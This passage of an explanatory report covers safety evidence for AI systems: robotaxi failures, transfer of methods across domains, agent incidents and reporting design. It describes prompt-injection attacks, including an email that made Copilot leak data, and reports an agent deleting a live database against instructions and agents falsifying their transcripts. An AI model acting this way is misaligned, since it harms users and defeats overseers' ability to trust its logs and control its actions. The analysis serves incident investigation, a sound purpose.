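| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Monitor whether the component still meets its safety requirements, control retraining and keep the safety argument current |
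| UL 4600 | The whole safety case for an autonomous product | Tie measurements to claims and revise the case when they disagree |

Under ISO 21448, the August release would be a newly discovered hazard for the whole car. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the company would examine the prediction component, including how its developers had changed it and whether its tests had included school buses. A company needs both views because a component can predict other road users' movements more accurately on average and still make the car more dangerous in one situation.

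These standards leave the company to choose most of the numbers. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers using ISO 21448 set criteria for acceptable risk, then turn them into measurable targets for particular types of scenario. One possible criterion is a "positive risk balance", meaning that the safety benefits outweigh any new risks. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes might satisfy that criterion even if its cars regularly drove past stopped school buses. A separate target for school buses would expose this danger to children even when the overall average is good.

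Researchers have also worked on keeping the safety case up to date. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which link claims to operating data so engineers can see which parts of the argument a new measurement affects. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to general-purpose models, using safety performance indicators and partly automated checks for inconsistencies. Software can flag that a violation contradicts a claim, but people still have to decide whether the proposed repair is good enough.

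Bloomfield and colleagues' template for systems that change over time separates the claim that the developer chose an adequate change from the claim that it implemented and deployed the change correctly. Waymo had good evidence that it deployed its change correctly, since it owns every affected car and knows which software each one runs. The later violations cast doubt on whether the change was adequate.

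### Cruise's pedestrian collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, as programmed, and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense because a car stopped in the road can cause another crash. The safety argument assumes that the software will identify the type of collision correctly and detect anyone under the car. Both assumptions failed in this crash. The misclassification could also have misled anyone monitoring the fleet, because an automated count of collisions by type would have recorded a dragged pedestrian as a side impact.

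Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first written reports to NHTSA left it out. In meetings with regulators, staff tried to show the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It found that managers had focused on correcting press reports that the Cruise car had caused the initial collision.

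California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it considered that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete reports, and it later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

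A software update could correct the response to a collision but not restore confidence in the company's reporting. Every safety case that relies on field data assumes that the developer reports what it finds, including the worst parts. A regulator that has reason to doubt this must also doubt the developer's other figures until someone independent has checked them.

### Can a developer explain away every failure?

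A sceptic could object that a safety case can never be refuted if it is revised after each failure. If one car passes a school bus because of a prediction error and another does so because of a remote agent, the developer corrects the prediction and retrains the agent. The cars keep driving, and after each repair the argument fits all the known events.

Revising the argument is reasonable, and refusing to would be worse, but a developer can explain almost any past failure in a way that leaves the rest of the case intact. A revision deserves credit if it makes a prediction that could prove wrong. In December, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient. If "sufficient" meant that violations would stop, the January event refuted it. If it meant only that they would become rarer, Waymo needed to say how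 much rarer and by when.

Fixing a threshold in advance forces the developer to make that prediction. The developer could still choose a lenient threshold, or change what it counts after the results arrive. To guard against this, it could file the definition and threshold with a regulator before installing the fix, and keep every earlier version of the claim along with the event that defeated it.

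Independent reviewers need the raw data to check whether the explanation is right and whether the developer has found the other cases. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would give the exposure. Publishing the totals from before and after the fix would let others test Waymo's claim of improvement and the agency's statement about later incidents.

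A review has little effect if nobody can act on it. The Austin district could only ask Waymo to stop driving at school times. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) notes that the NTSB can make recommendations but cannot enforce them. NHTSA can press for another recall. Texas began enforcing a requirement for state authorisation in June 2026 and opened a public complaints process, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Rules described by the Office of the Texas Governor allow immediate suspension if a company fails to update required information within 30 days of a material change. This helps keep the record accurate but doesn't limit dangerous driving.

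Koopman suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated violations would force a company to suspend service or stop operating in the conditions where they occur. The main objection is that suspending a robotaxi service entirely puts more people back in human-driven cars, which could cause more harm than it prevents if the robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes. Five other vehicles also passed the Austin bus in January, so a human driver in the Waymo's place might not have protected the children either.

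That is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a weak one against keeping the cars away from bus routes for a few hours on school days. Waymo has accepted similar limits for other hazards. NHTSA's letter about the construction-zone recall says Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. After its software let cars drive into standing water, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions as an interim measure, according to a separate NHTSA letter.

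A developer's earlier fixes are also evidence about whether its next one will work. Koopman counts two failed fixes for the school bus problem. If a developer has twice wrongly said that it fixed the same problem, a reviewer has good reason to ask for results from restricted or supervised driving before accepting a third fix.

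## Which methods carry over from one domain to another?

A hospital could check a repaired tool that flags scans much as a robotaxi company checks its fix for school buses. The hospital would state a claim about missed scans, decide how many misses would make it stop using the tool, and then count them. But the company's threshold of four illegal passes in four weeks would be no use to the hospital, because that number depends on how often the cars meet school buses.

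### Procedures, statistics, hazards and rates

Procedures are the easiest methods to borrow from another domain. American railways could try aviation's confidential reporting system without knowing how often aircraft crash. But few rail companies joined, so copying a procedure doesn't guarantee the same results.

Statistical methods carry over fairly easily. The zero-failure bound, for example, uses the same arithmetic for miles, scans and flight hours. Analysts still have to check the assumptions in each domain, because a record with no failures is much stronger evidence of safety for crashes than for missed clots.

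Lists of hazards partly carry over. The delivery robots that hit glass bus shelters are a useful warning to another maker of pavement robots, but not to a hospital. Hazards described more generally apply to more domains. For example, Waymo's school bus defect arose when a change to one part of the software disrupted another. A hospital that updates its image-processing software could take this as a reason to retest its clot detector. However, more general descriptions give engineers less guidance on what to test.

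Failure rates carry over least well, because each one is specific to a system and its operating conditions. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives the example of a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. An operator might want to reuse it in a room with safety equipment. The regulators advise checking the new conditions and the model's limitations first, since its developers may never have considered that room.

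A rate can mislead even if the machine is the same. Suppose a factory runs 100 robots for 6,000 hours each in a year, people are within reach of each robot for only 50 of those hours, and one person is injured. The injury rate is one per 600,000 running hours, or one per 5,000 hours with a person within reach.

A second factory plans to have people work beside the same robots for 2,000 hours a year. The rate per running hour gives an estimate of one injury per robot every 100 years, while the rate per hour with a person in reach gives one every two and a half years. The second estimate is more sensible, but it could be wrong if the new work brings people closer to the moving parts.

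### Six conditions

The methods that work in a new domain depend on the data available there. Six conditions account for most of the differences:

- Countable uses: people can agree on what one use is, such as a mile driven or a scan read.
- Known exposure: someone records the number of uses and lets the analyst see it.
- Visible failures: people normally notice a failure without searching for it.
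- Obtainable ground truth: an expert or a later test can establish the correct answer for a chosen case at a reasonable cost.
- A stable system: the software and its operating conditions stay much the same while the data accumulate.
- Limited dependence between copies: a fault in a shared model doesn't make many copies fail together.

When an AI system's failures aren't visible, reviewers can find them by checking its outputs against ground truth, if it is available. For example, an expert can usually find a missed clot by re-reading the scan. A sepsis prediction can't be checked this way once the patient has had antibiotics, because the treatment may have prevented the sepsis.

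Dependence is a bigger problem for AI than for human workers, because copies of an AI system can all start making the same mistake on the same day. Suppose a company has 3,000 robots, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the company should expect about three a year, and ten years without one would be practically impossible.

Now suppose the only danger is a flaw in the shared model that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of making every robot fail. The average is still three accidents a year, but they would happen 3,000 at a time, and the company has a 99% chance of going ten years without any. Ten accident-free years would therefore be almost no evidence of safety here, though they would be excellent evidence in the first case.

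A backup also adds less protection when it runs the same model as the system it backs up. If two monitors each miss one danger in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss a danger one time in a million. If they run the same model, and 5% of each monitor's misses come from a flaw that affects both, both will miss a danger about one time in 20,000. The nuclear regulators raise this concern about AI systems that operators install at several reactor sites.

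When many systems run the same model, hazards are easier to find. If one copy fails in an unexpected way, the others can probably fail the same way, so a single good report can lead to a fix for every copy.

### What each method needs

In this table, "either" means that a method needs visible failures or ground truth, but not both.

| Method | Countable uses | Known exposure | Visible failures | Ground truth | Stable system | Limited dependence |
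|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard discovery | No | No | One is enough | For that event | No | No |
| Rate estimation | Yes | Yes | Either | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmark comparison | Yes | Yes, for both sides | Either, for both sides | Either, for both sides | Yes | Yes |
| Precursor analysis | Yes | Only for a yearly total | Near misses | No | Yes | Between safeguards |
| Drift monitoring of inputs | Yes | No | No | No | During the baseline period | No |
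| Drift monitoring of errors | Yes | Yes | Either | Either | During the baseline period | Yes |
| Safety performance indicators | Yes | If the claim is a rate | Depends on the claim | Depends on the claim | During each counting period | If the claim is a rate |

Precursor analysis also needs a model of the remaining safeguards, which few users of AI outside nuclear power have.

A missing condition is sometimes easy to supply. A hospital can obtain ground truth by paying experts to re-read a random sample, a regulator can require companies to report exposure, and a company can keep a software version unchanged long enough to measure it. Dependence is harder to remove, because a company would have to run different models side by side, and those models may still have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

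### Five domains with different data

The main obstacle differs from one domain to the next.

| Domain | Suitable unit of exposure | Do people notice failures? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Miles | Crashes, yes; traffic violations, often not | Frequent updates, and mileage that most companies don't publish |
| Diagnostic imaging | Scans of patients who have the disease | Rarely | Experts' time |
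| Aircraft | Flights or flight hours | Usually | Targets too strict to test, and little experience with machine learning |
| Nuclear plants | Years of operation, or demands on a safety system | Usually, through tests and inspections | The same |
| Industrial robots | Hours with a person in reach | Injuries, yes | Injury records seldom include this exposure |

Driving and imaging could borrow methods from each other. A robotaxi company could copy the hospital audit by having reviewers watch a random sample of ordinary trips to find violations that its software didn't record. Makers of imaging tools could publish how many scans each version has read, as Waymo publishes the miles its cars have driven.

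Precursor analysis could also help hospitals, if they allow for dependence between safeguards. Suppose a software tool fails to flag 1,000 brain bleeds a year, and a radiologist later reads every scan. If the radiologist misses 5% of brain bleeds on average, a hospital that used this rate would expect 50 of those patients to go undiagnosed. But the tool and the radiologist may both struggle with the faintest bleeds. If the radiologist misses 20% of the bleeds that the tool missed, 200 patients go undiagnosed, four times the hospital's estimate.

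### Aviation: evidence within declared limits

Airlines record their flights in great detail, but machine learning is only now moving from research into practical use in aviation. In the meantime, according to *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, 2026), a developer has to show the agency that the system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, control over software versions, and data that represent the conditions of use.

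*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the machine-learning component needs its own operational design domain, which also guides how developers select and prepare its training data. For example, if the declared conditions for a runway-recognition component include low sun but its training images don't, a reviewer can see the gap before the aircraft flies.

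This approach can uncover missing evidence with little effort, but only for conditions that someone has declared. EASA therefore also asks how the operator will detect drift, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour after release. Hazard discovery and input monitoring suit this stage because neither needs a long record of failures.

EASA would scale the evidence to the risk and to how much people rely on the output. A software tool may need no special qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If a safety-related task relies on its output without that verification, the tool needs qualification. The agency warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so a developer who counts the human as a safeguard should measure how often people catch the system's mistakes.

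Much of this framework is still in draft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to each part of aviation. EASA's March 2024 concept paper gives guidance on systems that assist or cooperate with people. Its June 2026 draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, extends that guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

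### Nuclear power: limiting what the AI can do

The three nuclear regulators say in their 2024 paper that there is no method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance of an AI system's safety. The paper offers considerations for developers, not requirements or formal guidance.

An analyst can't include an AI component in a precursor calculation in the usual way without a failure probability for it. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that confidence in the component may have to come from the design around it. For example, simple conventional equipment could limit the AI's outputs to a safe range.

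Suppose an AI system sends 1,000 commands a year to a valve, and tests show only that fewer than one command in 1,000 is unsafe. The system might then send one unsafe command a year. If engineers add a limiter that blocks unsafe commands but misses one in every 10,000, an unsafe command would get through about once in 10,000 years. Even if every command were unsafe, one would get through only about once in ten years.

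The calculation assumes that the limiter fails independently of the AI. If both read the same faulty sensor, they could fail together. Engineers also need a simple rule for what is unsafe. They can write one for the position of a valve, and to some extent for a car about to hit an obstacle. There is no simple rule for recognising a wrong diagnosis, since hospitals wouldn't need the AI to diagnose patients if there were.

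A limiter also can't prevent indirect harm. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The system doesn't control the reactor, but less maintenance could make the turbines shut down unexpectedly more often, and the reactor would then shut down too. If this happened three times a year instead of once, the reactor's safety systems would be needed three times as often, and the chance of an accident from this cause would triple even though no safety system had become less reliable.

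The paper recommends asking how serious a failure would be and how much time people would have to catch it. An AI tool that helps design a safety system leaves time for checks, but an unnoticed error could be severe. An AI system that controls a reactor may leave no time, so either it has to work or something more dependable has to take over. Developers in other industries could ask the same two questions, even though they can't use a nuclear plant's failure rates.

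### General-purpose models and agents

General-purpose models meet few of the six conditions. It isn't even clear what counts as one use. Suppose a programming agent takes 500 steps per task and does serious damage in one task out of 20. Its failure rate is 5% if a use is a task, but 0.01% if a use is a step. Both figures are correct, so a developer can report whichever makes the agent look safer.

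A measured failure rate can mislead when users are hostile, because attackers repeat whatever works. Driving and imaging mostly avoid this problem. Cars, for example, encounter storms about as often as the climate produces them. Suppose attackers send an email agent 1,000 different malicious messages and one succeeds, giving a measured failure rate of 0.1%. If they then send that message 10,000 times, nearly every attack could succeed, although the software hasn't changed. Every copy of the model may also have the same weakness.

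In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, where several of them worked. They counted any fault in the service as an incident, whether or not it harmed anyone. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors' false alarm rate was also higher for generative AI, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

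The gap may partly reflect how new the services were, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors had been adapted from ones built for other software, so the figures may have improved since 2024. The figures also measure reliability more than safety. In a sample of severe incidents, about half involved slow or unavailable services, and 36% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or faulty content filters.

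People may report an even larger share of the incidents that involve bad output, because a monitor can detect a crashed server more easily than a misleading answer. Chen and colleagues note that users often report such output. But users can report only what they recognise as wrong, and a fault that neither people nor monitors noticed would not be in the data. The 38.3% is therefore a share of known incidents, and the extent of under-reporting is unknown.

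### What the Agent Incident Registry records

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events up to 5 September 2026. The registry covers demonstrated weaknesses as well as harm. In one record, a programming agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

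| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Comparisons can mislead when they mix records from researchers looking for weaknesses with records of attacks in real use and failures without an attacker. Among all records in which a generative AI agent acted, actual harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those involving assistants. Most of the assistant records come from researchers who were looking for weaknesses, so this gap is not good evidence that autonomy makes agents far more dangerous. If we count only attacks in real use and failures without an attacker, actual harm occurred in 30 of 33 records for fully autonomous agents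 and six of seven for assistants, which is too close to show a difference.

Neither comparison gives a failure rate because, as Kumar and colleagues state, the registry contains no exposure data. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in how dangerous agents appear in the registry.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, checks whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the information they retrieve. Every case involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake. Developers can use the 92 real failures without an attacker to build the missing tests.

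The public record often lacks the details needed to do this well. For 390 of the 487 events, the sources contain no information on how the safeguards performed. None of the records establishes what level of access the agent had to its tools.

### What an investigation of an agent needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three kinds of information that would fill these gaps. Activity logs show what the agent received, the reasoning it produced and what it did. System documentation shows which version was running and what had recently changed. Tool information shows what the agent could access, such as a browser, a database or a bank account, and any errors that occurred there.

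They use the Copilot leak to show why investigators need all three. The software around the model failed to filter out the hidden instructions. The model may then have mistaken them for the user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better filtering might stop this email in either case, but a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which mistake it made, and public accounts of the leak don't establish that.

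Much of the information is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes in the report from what the developer keeps. A report would state the exact version, describe the tools and include logs with private details removed. The developer would keep the complete logs, a history of changes and the means to rerun the event, and would give investigators access if the harm justified it.

This works only if the logs still exist when someone asks for them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. If nothing flagged a harmful session and a customer discovered the damage on day 45, the log could be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. Longer storage costs more and puts more private data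 at risk in a breach.

Logs can also be unreliable. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and some agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their transcripts. Investigators should compare an agent's logs with records the agent can't edit, such as those kept by the database or website it used.

A company can make an agent easier to assess by narrowing its job. Suppose a shop's agent handles 50,000 refund requests a month and can pay at most $100 on each. Staff check 600 random decisions and find no wrongful refunds. By the zero-failure bound, fewer than 0.5% are wrongful, so the shop loses at most about $25,000 a month. If fraudsters then find a trick that works, the 0.5% bound no longer applies. A fixed limit on total refunds would still cap the loss, like the limiter on the valve.

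### One reporting system or many

The strongest reason for a common reporting system is that many industries now use the same models. Suppose a language model occasionally swaps two numbers when it summarises a table. A hospital, a bank and an airline each see this once and treat it as a minor error. If they report to three separate regulators, nobody may connect the cases.

A common system would also make records easier to compare. The OECD has published a common framework for reports from all sectors and countries. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses involving AI. A shared system might be cheaper than a separate one for each industry.

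Sector systems collect details that a general form would miss. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes by the same vehicle with similar injuries, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A general database might give both the same labels, although engineers would need different fixes. Sector regulators also know which benchmarks are fair, and many can order a recall or an inspection.

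A reasonable compromise is a short set of core fields for every report, with further fields for each domain.

| Part of the report | Possible fields |
|---|---|
| Shared core | Dates of the event and its discovery; product, version and underlying model; actual harm; possible harm; whether someone stepped in |
| Driving | Location, road type, speed change, airbag deployment, who was supervising |
| Diagnostic imaging | Type of scan, scanner, the tool's output, source of the ground truth |
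| Aircraft and nuclear plants | Remaining safeguards, phase of operation, whether copies elsewhere have the same fault |
| Industrial robots | Task, distance from people, recent changes to the program or layout |
| Agents | Tools and permissions, presence of an attacker, where the logs are and when they expire |

If incident reports recorded actual and possible harm in separate fields, analysts could include or exclude near misses without first agreeing on what counts as an incident.

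The core should also distinguish faults from events. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. If a faulty update affects 200 hospitals, engineers have one fault to fix, but a health agency has to deal with all 200. Each hospital's report could have its own number, plus a second number for the fault that all the reports share. The Agent Incident Registry gives a whole attack campaign a single record, which avoids duplicates but makes a campaign with 10,000 victims look the same as one with ten.

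The underlying model may be the hardest core field to fill in. A hospital knows which product it bought, but often not whose language model the product uses or when the supplier last changed it. Suppliers would have to disclose this to their customers or to the regulator. Some would object that it reveals a trade secret, so the regulator might need to keep the field confidential while using it to match reports.

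Using the same core fields in every industry's incident reports would not make totals comparable between industries. A combined count of crashes and missed clots can't be turned into a meaningful rate, because exposure is measured in miles for one and scans for the other. Sector regulators would therefore still need to collect exposure in their own units. They could forward the core fields to a common registry, whose staff would look for the same model failing in different industries.
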